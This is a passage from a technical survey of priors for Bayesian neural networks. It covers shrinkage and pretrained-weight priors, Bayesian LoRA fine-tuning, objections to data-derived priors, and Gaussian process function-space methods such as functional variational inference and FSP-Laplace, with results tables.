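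The tests used networks with one hidden layer of 16 units, near-exact sampling and a guess of $p_0 = 4$. In a simulated regression problem, only five of the ten inputs affected the output. The table gives the root-mean-square test error, averaged over five data sets. The regularised horseshoe is the horseshoe with the same cap on its widths, and the two Dirichlet priors differ in how heavy the tails of $\lambda_j$ are.

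| Prior | 100 examples, independent inputs | 100 examples, correlated inputs | 500 examples, independent inputs | 500 examples, correlated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.60 | 2.55 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| Regularised horseshoe | 2.08 | 1.58 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| Dirichlet horseshoe | 2.36 | 1.85 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| Dirichlet Student-t | 1.89 | 1.52 | 1.11 | 1.05 |

All the shrinkage priors beat the Gaussian, mainly when data were scarce. The Dirichlet priors differed more from the ordinary horseshoe when the experimenters removed small weights. On measurements of abalone shells, networks with Dirichlet priors lost almost no accuracy when 80% to 90% of the weights in each sampled network were set to zero, while networks with the Gaussian or horseshoe prior began to lose accuracy at about 40% to 50%.

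On a breast cancer data set with 114 test cases, the Gaussian network made seven errors and each of the others made four, a difference too small to mean much. The Dirichlet Student-t network was the most robust to small adversarial changes in the inputs, and the Gaussian network was the best calibrated.

These networks are small and have meaningful inputs, so it is easy to defend the belief that only a few inputs matter. The main experiments did not vary the temperature, so they do not show whether the new priors reduce the cold posterior effect.

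### Priors centred on pretrained weights

A modeller can centre the prior on one particular trained network instead of copying general patterns. This suits transfer learning, in which a network trained on a large data set is adapted to a smaller task. Standard practice uses the pretrained weights only as a starting point for training, so the loss has no term that keeps the network near them.

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, turned the pretrained network into a prior in three steps:

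1. They took a ResNet-50 that had learned from ImageNet pictures without labels, continued training it for a while, and fitted a Gaussian to the weights it passed through. Its covariance has a diagonal part and a low-rank part, which records the few directions in which the weights varied most.
2. They multiplied the covariance by a factor of at least 1, which they chose on held-out data from the new task. A posterior gets narrower as pretraining data accumulate, but certainty about the old task is not certainty about the new one.
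3. They gave the new output layer a zero-mean isotropic Gaussian and sampled the posterior for the new task.

On four image classification tasks, sampling with the learned prior was generally most accurate, followed by ordinary optimisation with the same prior, then standard transfer learning. Sampling with a zero-mean prior was less accurate than standard transfer learning, though it had a better test likelihood on CIFAR-10. The learned prior helped most with intermediate amounts of data.

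Step 2 could decide whether the method worked at all. A prior that was too narrow hurt performance much more than one that was too wide, because it held the network near weights that were wrong for the new task.

The shape of the covariance also mattered. On CIFAR-100, the full method consistently beat an isotropic Gaussian with the same centre. One possible reason is that the effect of an isotropic prior still depends on how the pretrained weights are scaled. In the two-weight example, $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$, an isotropic prior with standard deviation 0.05 gives the slope a standard deviation of about 0.07 when centred on the weights $(1, 1)$, but 0.5 when centred on the equivalent weights $(10, 0.1)$. A fitted covariance can instead be narrow in the directions to which the function is sensitive.

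Fitting the covariance requires the original training data and as much computing time as about 30 more passes through them. *On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials* (2025), which adapts pretrained models of the forces between atoms, calls this impractical for already pretrained models and uses the isotropic version instead. It found only two earlier attempts to use such priors to transfer existing knowledge.

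### Why pretraining gives a weight a meaning

The zero-mean isotropic prior is the same for every hidden unit in a layer. Centring the prior on pretrained weights removes this symmetry. If a pretrained unit responds to vertical edges, for example, the prior expresses the belief that it will keep doing roughly that. The network's output changes almost linearly with small changes in the weights, so a narrow prior around the pretrained weights also expresses the belief that the new function will resemble the old one, which is something people can have opinions about.

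Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how often random changes to a pretrained network's weights improve its performance on a task. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.005 to every weight of pretrained Qwen2.5 language models, which have between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. The proportion of changes that improved performance rose steadily with model size. Most of the improved models were specialists, better at one task and worse at others. Near untrained weights, good solutions were too rare to find by guessing.

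The effect also appeared in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Without pretraining, small random changes to the weights hardly altered the predictions. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, such changes produced many different plausible continuations, some of which fitted a new curve well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network predicted lines almost perfectly, and changing the weights slightly gave little variety. The variety of predictions under a prior centred on pretrained weights therefore depends on the variety of the pretraining data.

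The method resembles Bayesian inference by rejection. It draws thousands of random changes to a trained network's weights, keeps the 50 or so that do best on the training data, and combines the resulting models' answers by vote. On language models of up to 8 billion weights, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods that used the same amount of computation, though some of the gains came from better formatting of the answers rather than better reasoning. Sampling this way from a zero-mean Gaussian over billions of weights would be hopeless.

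### Bayesian fine-tuning of large models

A posterior over all the weights of a large language model takes too much memory, so most researchers put a distribution only on the fine-tuning update. In LoRA, the update to a weight matrix is a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = UV$, whose shared inner dimension $K$ is called the rank. If every entry of $U$ and $V$ has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, each entry of $\Delta W$ has mean zero and variance $K\sigma^4$. The prior over the weights is therefore centred on the pretrained model.

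*Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* shows how to estimate $\theta = K\sigma^4$ before fine-tuning. Let $r_n$ be the label of example $n$ minus the pretrained model's prediction, and $g_n$ the gradient of that prediction with respect to the update. Label noise is independent between examples, but every example shares the same unknown update, so for two different examples

$$\mathbb{E}[r_n r_m] \approx \theta\, \langle g_n, g_m \rangle.$$

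If the pretrained model makes related errors on examples with similar gradients, $\theta$ must be large. Fitting this equation to all the pairs by least squares gives an estimate of $\theta$. The approximation is accurate only when the prior keeps changes in the output small. For larger changes, the estimated prior is too narrow. According to the formula, the best prior precision should fall with the square root of the rank. In experiments on a language model, it fell about in proportion to the rank. The difference comes from the linearised method used for the predictions.

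Researchers are interested in such methods partly because ordinary fine-tuning tends to make models overconfident. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports better likelihood with competitive accuracy in tests that include a language model with 30 billion weights. Computational demands are still an obstacle, and *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) compresses the space of updates further to reduce them.

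### The circularity objection

A prior should express what the modeller thinks before seeing the data, but all these priors come from data. One objection is that the same data may be counted twice. Fortuin and colleagues chose their priors after looking at networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then tested them on the same data sets. They reply that they took only the general shape of the distribution from the trained weights, and that Bayesian networks usually underfit.

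Choosing among a few priors by marginal likelihood overstates the evidence only slightly. Suppose a modeller picks whichever of four priors gives the highest marginal likelihood. If the modeller had instead mixed the four with equal weight before seeing the data, the mixture's marginal likelihood would be at least a quarter of the best one. Picking the best prior therefore overstates the log evidence by at most $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ nats for the whole training set. This bound does not apply to a prior centred on a network trained on the same labels, because the modeller has then chosen a separate mean for every weight.

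Learning the prior from different data avoids the problem. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues argue that learning a prior is legitimate as long as it doesn't use the labelled data for the new task, and that every informative prior comes from earlier data. Their own method uses a little of the new data to choose the covariance's scaling factor. The LoRA estimate needs no fine-tuned model, but it uses the training labels, so it still depends on the data even though it is made before fine-tuning. Both methods use the data to choose only one or two numbers, which is a minor problem.

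The other form of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that trained weights reflect the training method as well as the task. Earlier work cited by Fortuin and colleagues found that SGD can itself produce heavy tails, so a heavy-tailed prior may copy an effect of the optimiser. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* leaves open whether a prior should imitate these tails or counteract them. Heavy-tailed priors have performed poorly in convolutional networks, which shows that imitating the tails can be the wrong choice.

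Single trained networks also misrepresent the posterior. Fortuin and colleagues describe their procedure as a rough version of expectation maximisation, which alternates between finding the posterior under the current prior and refitting the prior to it. Suppose the prior variance is 1, and the data leave 95% of the weights unconstrained and fix the rest at 2 or −2. Refitting to the whole posterior gives a variance of $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 4 = 1.15$. Refitting to the MAP solution, where the unconstrained weights are zero, gives 0.2. The second prior would be much too narrow, although the data gave no evidence against the wider one. Fortuin and colleagues trained without weight decay, which leaves unconstrained weights at their random starting values, and they set the widths of their priors separately.

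Neither form of the objection rules out using the prior as a regulariser, because performance on new data can show whether it helps. The objection matters more if the prior is meant to express a belief about the task.

### A consistency condition

Bayes' rule offers a way to check a prior against the posteriors it leads to. Averaged over data sets drawn from the model itself, the posterior always equals the prior:

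$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D} \sim p(\mathcal{D})}\big[p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\big] = \int p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)\,d\mathcal{D} = p(w).$$

This identity holds for any prior when the data sets are drawn from the model. If they come from the world instead, it becomes a condition that a prior can fail to meet, because the prior should then equal the average of the posteriors that real data produce.

The isotropic Gaussian seems to fail where its density is highest, at all-zero weights, but this alone is weak evidence against it because hardly any of its mass lies near zero. A network with all-zero weights gives every class the same probability. In the experiment with two classes of handwritten digits, the training labels were about $e^{5500}$ times as probable under the network's prior as under uniform guessing, so Bayes' rule reduces the density at zero by that factor. With a single labelled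 example, the density at zero would not change.

The condition is stricter for larger data sets. Suppose that every coin from a mint is fair, and that a modeller has a flat prior over a coin's probability of heads. After one toss per coin, half the posteriors lean towards heads and half towards tails. These posteriors average to the flat prior, so the condition holds even though the prior is wrong. After 1,000 tosses per coin, every posterior is concentrated near one half, so the condition fails. With large data sets, the prior has to match the actual variation between coins.

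For a network with a single task and plenty of data, this would require a prior that is already concentrated on the networks that solve the task, which nobody could write down in advance. Trying to reach it by learning from one data set goes wrong. If a modeller keeps replacing the prior with the posterior and updating on the same data, the posterior after ten updates is

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)^{10}\, p(w),$$

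where $p(w)$ is the original prior. This is a likelihood cooled to $T = 0.1$. A completely flexible prior fitted to its own training data thus ends up counting the data many times, and restricting the prior to a simple family is what limits the damage.

The condition makes more sense for a collection of related tasks, where it requires the prior to match how good weights vary from task to task. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) take a similar approach to learning a prior over weights in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*. They train a second model that turns each data set into an approximate posterior, and fit one prior to the whole collection. A new task can then start from a prior that was not fitted to its own labels, if there are enough related data sets to learn from.

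## Priors stated over functions

A modeller with no opinion about individual weights may still know how quickly ozone levels change from week to week, or that demand follows a yearly cycle. Function-space methods use this knowledge by describing plausible functions, usually with a Gaussian process, and making the network match that description. Some methods adjust the weight prior until networks with randomly drawn weights behave like draws from the process. Others skip the weight prior and directly penalise functions that are implausible under the process.

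### Stating a belief with a kernel

A Gaussian process states its beliefs through the kernel. A common choice is the RBF kernel, which Tran and colleagues write as

$$\kappa(x, x') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{l^2}\Big).$$

The amplitude $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the function's value at any input. The lengthscale $l$ determines how far apart two inputs must be before their outputs become nearly unrelated.

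Suppose a modeller wants to predict ozone from the day of the year and thinks that the seasonal pattern rarely departs from the average by more than 10 units. That suggests $\alpha = 5$. With $l = 60$ days, the correlation is 0.97 between levels ten days apart and 0.02 between levels 120 days apart. A random function from this process crosses its average level about $\sqrt{2}/(\pi l)$ times per day, which is 2.7 times a year. With $l = 10$ days, it would cross 16 times a year. Someone who knows about ozone can use these crossing rates to judge which value of $l$ is more sensible.

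The form of the kernel encodes other beliefs about the function. Functions drawn with an RBF kernel are perfectly smooth, while those drawn with a Matérn-1/2 kernel are jagged, like a share price. A periodic kernel gives inputs exactly one period apart a correlation of 1. The sum of two kernels is the kernel for the sum of two independent functions, such as a slow trend plus a yearly cycle.

A modeller who is unsure about $\alpha$ and $l$ can give them distributions too. For data sets with $D$ standardised inputs, Tran and colleagues use a log-normal distribution for $l$ with median $\sqrt{2D}$. With eight inputs, the median is 4, and 95% of the probability lies between about 0.6 and 28. The median is the typical distance between two random input points, so it is a convention that suits many data sets rather than a belief about any one of them. Tran and colleagues admit that their use of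 Gaussian process priors is "essentially heuristic".

### Tuning the weight prior

Tran and colleagues keep independent zero-mean Gaussians on the weights, but give each layer one variance for its weights and another for its biases. They then search for the variances that make the network's prior over functions closest to a chosen Gaussian process.

The Wasserstein distance can measure how close a network's prior is to a target Gaussian process. It is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two zero-mean Gaussians at a single input, it is 0.80 times the difference between their standard deviations. The ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units and unit-variance weights had an output standard deviation of 22.4, so its distance from a process with amplitude 1 is about 17. Reducing the standard deviation of the outgoing weights from 1 to 0.045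 brings the distance close to zero. With several inputs, the distance also depends on how the outputs vary together, so the process's lengthscale matters.

The algorithm has six steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs. For regression, Tran and colleagues use 100, of which 70% are training inputs and 30% are random points from the input range.
2. Draw 128 functions from the Gaussian process and 128 networks from the current weight prior, and record their values at these inputs.
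3. Train a second small network to give higher scores to the process's functions than to the networks' functions, while keeping its slope close to 1. After 200 updates, the difference between the average scores estimates the Wasserstein distance.
4. Adjust the layer variances by one gradient step to reduce this difference.
5. Repeat from step 1 until the variances settle.
6. Fix the weight prior and sample the posterior with the training labels.

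The search needs only samples from both distributions, whereas minimising a KL divergence would require the density of the network's outputs, which has no simple formula. When Tran and colleagues tried KL-based versions, the match improved for a few iterations and then deteriorated. The search uses the training inputs, as the EmpCov prior does, but not the labels.

The table gives root-mean-square test errors for networks with two hidden tanh layers. The fixed prior gives every weight unit variance, and the networks divide each layer's sum by the square root of its width.

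| Data set | Fixed Gaussian | Fixed Gaussian, cold posterior | Matched Gaussian | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 5.49 | 5.39 | 4.80 | 5.23 |
| Power plant output | 4.01 | 4.00 | 3.72 | 3.86 |
| Protein structure | 4.38 | 4.33 | 3.66 | 4.44 |
| Wine quality | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.609 | 0.615 |

The matched prior also reduced the error with HMC, from 5.37 to 4.72 on the concrete data and from 3.93 to 3.44 on the power data, so inaccurate sampling does not explain the improvement. In deeper networks, however, two variances per layer were sometimes not enough. With eight hidden layers, the matched Gaussian did slightly worse than the fixed one on the protein data, with an error of 4.59 against 4.53.

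A more flexible version gives each layer's variance its own distribution, so the training data can also influence it. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, Tran and colleagues found these accuracies:

| Method | LeNet-5 | VGG-16 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Gaussian | 74.7% | 81.5% | 85.3% |
| Fixed Gaussian, cold posterior | 74.1% | 82.3% | 87.7% |
| Matched Gaussian | 75.2% | 83.3% | 86.9% |
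| Random layer variances, unmatched | 75.2% | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Random layer variances, matched | 76.5% | 87.0% | 88.2% |
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 71.1% | 82.0% | 87.8% |

The matched prior with random variances was the most accurate for all three networks. But for the two larger ones, most of the improvement over the fixed Gaussian came from making the variances random. On VGG-16, random variances added 4.6 points and matching then added 1.0. Cooling also helped the ResNet-20, which conflicts with the earlier evidence that the cold posterior effect on the full CIFAR-10 set depends on data augmentation. The reason is unclear because the experiments differ in several details.

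Tran and colleagues also compared matching with a search on validation data. For a network with one hidden layer and four prior variances, trying nine values of each required training 6,561 configurations, which took more than a day on 512 processor cores. The search found slightly better variances than matching did, but matching can run on a four-core laptop. Variances chosen by a Laplace approximation to the marginal likelihood did worse than matched ones when used with sampling, and on CIFAR-10 they did worse than even the fixed Gaussian. Tran and colleagues attribute this to those variances being closely tied to the Laplace approximation that produced them.

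### Learning the activation function

The activation function limits which kernels a wide network can produce, whatever the layer variances. With a ReLU, no choice of variances produces an RBF kernel.

Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2024), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, therefore train the activation function together with the variances. In their main experiments, the activation function is itself a tiny network with five hidden units. They also use a different version of the Wasserstein distance, which has a formula when both distributions are Gaussian:

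$$\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\,\Sigma_2\,\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

The means and covariances come from 512 draws from each prior, so estimating the distance doesn't require training a second network. The formula is accurate only if the network is wide enough for its outputs to be nearly Gaussian.

On a regression problem with one input, Sendera and colleagues' single wide layer with a learned activation matched the target process's prior more closely than Tran and colleagues' three-layer networks, with a Wasserstein distance of 7.0 against 7.5 to 8.1. Its posterior mean was further from that of the exact Gaussian process, with a squared error of 0.78 against 0.11 to 0.28 for Tran and colleagues' networks. These errors come from Sendera and colleagues' own table and contradict their statement that the posterior match is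 as good or better.

Two priors whose typical draws look alike can still give different posteriors, because only a small fraction of draws fit the data and the priors may differ in that fraction. The sampler may also have contributed to the error. The learned activation did much better on a classification problem with two inputs, where its mean prediction differed from the Gaussian process's by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.07 for an activation derived mathematically for the same kernel.

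### Writing the kernel into the weight prior

Alberts and Bilionis avoid the search by building the kernel into the density of the weights. Their method uses Mercer's theorem, which splits a kernel into a series of patterns $\phi_n$ (here functions of the input, not activations) with variances $\lambda_n$. A draw from the Gaussian process is a sum of these patterns in random amounts, and $\lambda_n$ is the variance of the amount of pattern $n$. The Mercer prior is

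$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{n} \frac{c_n(w)^2}{\lambda_n}\Big), \qquad c_n(w) = \int f(x; w)\,\phi_n(x)\,dx,$$

where $c_n(w)$ is the amount of pattern $n$ in the network's function. Weights get a low density if their function contains a lot of a pattern that the process considers rare.

Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, is one of the test cases. On the interval from 0 to 1, its patterns are sine waves with $\lambda_n = 1/\big((n-\tfrac12)^2\pi^2\big)$. One unit of the first pattern lowers the log density by 1.2 nats, and one unit of the tenth lowers it by 445. The prior therefore strongly discourages fast oscillations but places no separate restriction on any single weight.

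Alberts and Bilionis estimate the sum and the integrals from random samples, which is enough for a sampler that tolerates noisy gradients. The computation per step grows in proportion to the number of weights. The ridgelet prior, an earlier method with the same aim, requires inverting a matrix for each layer, and that computation grows with the cube of the width.

This density depends on the weights only through the function, which can make it improper in networks with a continuous symmetry. For $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$, the density is constant along each curve where $w_1 w_2$ is fixed, so by the earlier rescaling argument its integral is infinite. Bounding the weights or multiplying by a weak Gaussian would make the prior proper, but would also reintroduce a preference among weights that compute the same function.

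The probability of a function also depends on how many weight settings compute it. The formula does not correct for this, so the network's draws only approximate the process. Alberts and Bilionis give numerical evidence that the approximation to Brownian motion improves as the network gets wider.

### Variational inference over functions

A more radical approach is to do without a prior over the weights. In *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), Sun, Zhang, Shi and Grosse kept the variational objective but replaced the KL divergence between weight distributions with one between distributions over functions:

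$$\mathbb{E}_{f \sim Q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid f)\big] - \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, P).$$

Here $P$ is a Gaussian process and $Q$ is the distribution over functions that the network's uncertain weights produce.

If $P$ comes from a weight prior on the same network, the divergence between functions is never larger than the divergence between weights, and it can be far smaller. In the linear network with $M$ hidden units, a mean-field distribution had to diverge from the weight prior by $\sqrt{M}$ nats to give the function an average slope of 1. The resulting distribution over slopes is roughly normal with mean 1 and variance 1, while the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. The divergence between these is about half a nat at any large width. Penalizing the divergence between functions therefore no longer favors ignoring the data in wide networks.

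Sun and colleagues proved that the function-space divergence equals the largest divergence between the two distributions' outputs at any finite set of inputs. Searching every such set is impossible, so they averaged the divergence over randomly chosen sets. The density of the network's outputs has no formula, so they estimated the gradient of the divergence from samples.

### Why the divergence is infinite

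Sun and colleagues suspected that the divergence could be infinite in some cases. Burt, Ober and colleagues proved in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (2020) that it is infinite for essentially every ordinary network paired with a Gaussian process that has infinitely many independent patterns, such as one with an RBF kernel.

The KL divergence from a network's distribution over functions $Q$ to a Gaussian process prior $P$ is infinite if $Q$ puts probability where $P$ has none. For example, a one-weight network $f(x) = wx$ always satisfies $f(2) = 2f(1)$, but a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel gives this exact relation a probability of zero. A network with a million weights has the same problem at a million and one inputs, because its outputs there lie on a surface of at most a million dimensions, which also has zero probability under the Gaussian process.

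Adding independent noise to the outputs of both distributions makes the divergence finite, but its value then depends on the noise. In the one-weight example, every tenfold reduction in the noise's standard deviation adds 2.3 nats to the divergence, which grows without limit. Averaging the divergence over random input sets can also give a finite value, but that value does not approximate the true divergence.

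Burt and colleagues tested the averaging separately on Bayesian linear regression with fixed features, where the function-space divergence is finite and the exact posterior is known. All the approximate methods overfitted to some extent. This makes sense because an average cannot exceed the maximum, so averaging understates the penalty. Estimating gradients from samples tended to make the overfitting worse. They warn that a method can score well on test data while approximating the posterior badly.

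*Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the divergence stays finite if the prior and the approximate posterior use the same network. Burt and colleagues proved that the divergence between two ReLU networks with one hidden layer is infinite if their widths differ. However, using the same network means that the prior over functions comes from a prior over weights, which the modeller must still choose.

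### A regularised divergence

In *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, Cinquin and Bamler (2024) accept that the ordinary KL divergence cannot work and replace it with a regularized version. They treat the network as linear in its weights near the current mean, which makes its distribution over functions Gaussian. They add a small constant $\gamma$ to the variances of the approximate posterior and the prior in every direction, which makes the divergence finite for any positive $\gamma$. They treat the objective as a penalised fit to the data and do not prove a new bound on the marginal likelihood.

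They set $\gamma = 10^{-10}$ and report that a wide range of values works, although large ones weaken the prior. On eleven regression data sets, their method had the best average rank (1.5) for test log-likelihood among six methods for Bayesian networks. Sun and colleagues' method averaged 2.0, and mean-field inference over weights averaged 3.5.

The activation function still limited which processes the network could imitate. Small ReLU networks tended to underfit when the prior was smooth and to lose their uncertainty when it was rough. Small tanh networks worked with most standard kernels.

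### FSP-Laplace

Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, avoid comparing distributions at all. They train the network with a penalty on its function, much as weight decay penalises its weights:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\big(y_i \mid f(x_i; w)\big) + \frac{1}{2}\,(f_C - \mu_C)^\top K_C^{-1}\,(f_C - \mu_C).$$

The subscript $C$ refers to the "context points", a set of inputs chosen for evaluating the penalty. The vector $f_C$ contains the network's outputs there, $\mu_C$ contains the process's means, and $K_C$ contains the kernel values between the points.

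Suppose the process has mean zero and amplitude 1, and two context points have a correlation of 0.9. If the network outputs 1 at both points, the penalty is 0.53. If it outputs 1 at one point and −1 at the other, the penalty is 10. This kernel favors similar outputs at the two points, so a function with very different outputs there needs strong support from the data.

After training, Cinquin and colleagues apply a Laplace approximation. Because the penalty, like the Mercer prior, depends only on the function, a continuous symmetry makes the implied density over weights impossible to normalise. They replace the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights and assign no variance to directions the penalty does not constrain. The ordinary Laplace approximation would give flat directions the full variance of the weight prior. They also drop poorly determined directions until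 the predicted variance at every context point is no larger than the Gaussian process's.

They tested the method on two scientific problems where people have real prior knowledge. The first was forecasting carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa observatory, using a kernel from a standard textbook that models this record very accurately. The second was estimating ocean currents in the Gulf of Mexico from a few drifting buoys, using a kernel that reflects the physics of fluids.

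| Method | CO₂, squared error | CO₂, log-likelihood | Currents, squared error | Currents, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSP-Laplace | 8.9 | −6,015 | 0.0169 | 0.28 |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 38.4 | −13,595 | 0.0184 | −35.3 |
| Ordinary Laplace | 28.3 | −16,140 | 0.0320 | −126,845 |
| Gaussian process alone | 35.7 | −2,124 | 0.0131 | −0.51 |

FSP-Laplace beat the ordinary Laplace approximation on every measure. The carbon dioxide networks, including the one with the ordinary Laplace approximation, also received periodic features as inputs, so those features alone do not explain the extra accuracy of FSP-Laplace. The Gaussian process had the best log-likelihood on the carbon dioxide record because all the networks underestimated its noise. *laplax* includes an implementation of FSP-Laplace.

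### The match depends on the chosen inputs

All the methods that compare or penalise outputs do so at a finite set of inputs. Elsewhere, the architecture can determine how the network behaves. Burt and colleagues' proof does not rule out a network approximating a Gaussian process well, and they mention methods that successfully approximate one with finitely many parameters. But the approximation has to cover the inputs where people will use the model.

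With one or two inputs, a few hundred points can cover the whole range. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixel values, and images with random pixels look like static. Cinquin and colleagues compared random images with a more realistic choice, KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. They trained networks on one image data set and measured how accurately a threshold on the network's uncertainty separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Cinquin and Bamler ran the same comparison for their regularised divergence:

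| Method | Training data | KMNIST context points | Random context points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSP-Laplace | MNIST | 97.7% | 89.5% |
| FSP-Laplace | Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 79.7% |
| Regularised KL | MNIST | 98.0% | 92.1% |
| Regularised KL | Fashion-MNIST | 99.7% | 85.3% |

In the FSP-Laplace experiments, the ordinary Laplace approximation scored 90.7% for MNIST and 80.1% for Fashion-MNIST. FSP-Laplace did no better when it used random context points, so its advantage came from showing the network realistic unfamiliar images. If a modeller can guess what unfamiliar inputs will look like, context points are a practical way to use that knowledge, which the kernel alone did not supply.

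These methods draw new points at every training step, which covers more of the input space over time but cannot help with kinds of input the modeller never thought to include.

### Beliefs about functions of images

Amplitude and lengthscale have clear meanings for ozone, but not for photographs. The RBF kernel measures similarity by the distance between pixel values, and moving a detailed photograph sideways by a few pixels can change most of those values without changing its label.

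The prior that worked best for Tran and colleagues on CIFAR-10 illustrates the difficulty. Its target process has a median lengthscale of 512 and a median variance of 8. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so two images with standardised pixels typically lie about $\sqrt{2 \times 3072} \approx 78$ apart. The correlation between their outputs is

$$\exp(-78^2/512^2) \approx 0.98.$$

Each class score therefore has a standard deviation of 2.8, but it typically differs between two images by only about 0.6. A typical draw from this process favours the same few classes for almost every photograph, the same problem Wenzel and colleagues found in the untrained ResNet-20. The target represents beliefs about photographs poorly, and the matched prior's good accuracy supports it only as a regulariser.

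Cinquin and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to find good function priors for high-dimensional inputs such as images. FSP-Laplace and the ordinary Laplace approximation both reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, while FSP-Laplace reached 90.9% and the ordinary approximation 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST. FSP-Laplace's gains were much larger on the scientific problems, where the kernel expressed existing knowledge.

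### Whether the network is still needed

If a network imitates a Gaussian process perfectly, the modeller could use the process instead. For the ocean currents, with only 20 observations, the Gaussian process alone had a lower squared error than any of the networks. Cinquin and Bamler suggest that the physical kernel described the currents so well that the network's own tendencies only made the predictions worse.

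Alberts and Bilionis defend the network mainly on computational grounds. Exact inference with a Gaussian process takes time that grows with the cube of the number of data points, while a network can learn from small batches. This is a good reason to use a network to imitate a Gaussian process on a large data set, but on this argument the network only saves computation. Approximate Gaussian processes can also handle large data sets, so the saving is not always decisive.

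For images, the network contributes much more. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel cannot learn which features of an image matter. In Cinquin and colleagues' experiments, an approximate Gaussian process correctly classified 93.0% of MNIST images and 84.8% of Fashion-MNIST images. Every version of the convolutional network did much better on the same data, except one that used Sun and colleagues' method, which was only slightly more accurate on MNIST, at 94.3%.

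Matching a network's prior only loosely to a Gaussian process can preserve the network's advantage on images. Tran and colleagues' simplest version changes only two variances per layer, so it leaves the convolutional architecture intact and cannot turn a ResNet-20 into a Gaussian process on pixels. A closer match would make the prior easier to interpret, but on images it would also bring the network's predictions closer to those of the Gaussian process, which is less accurate.
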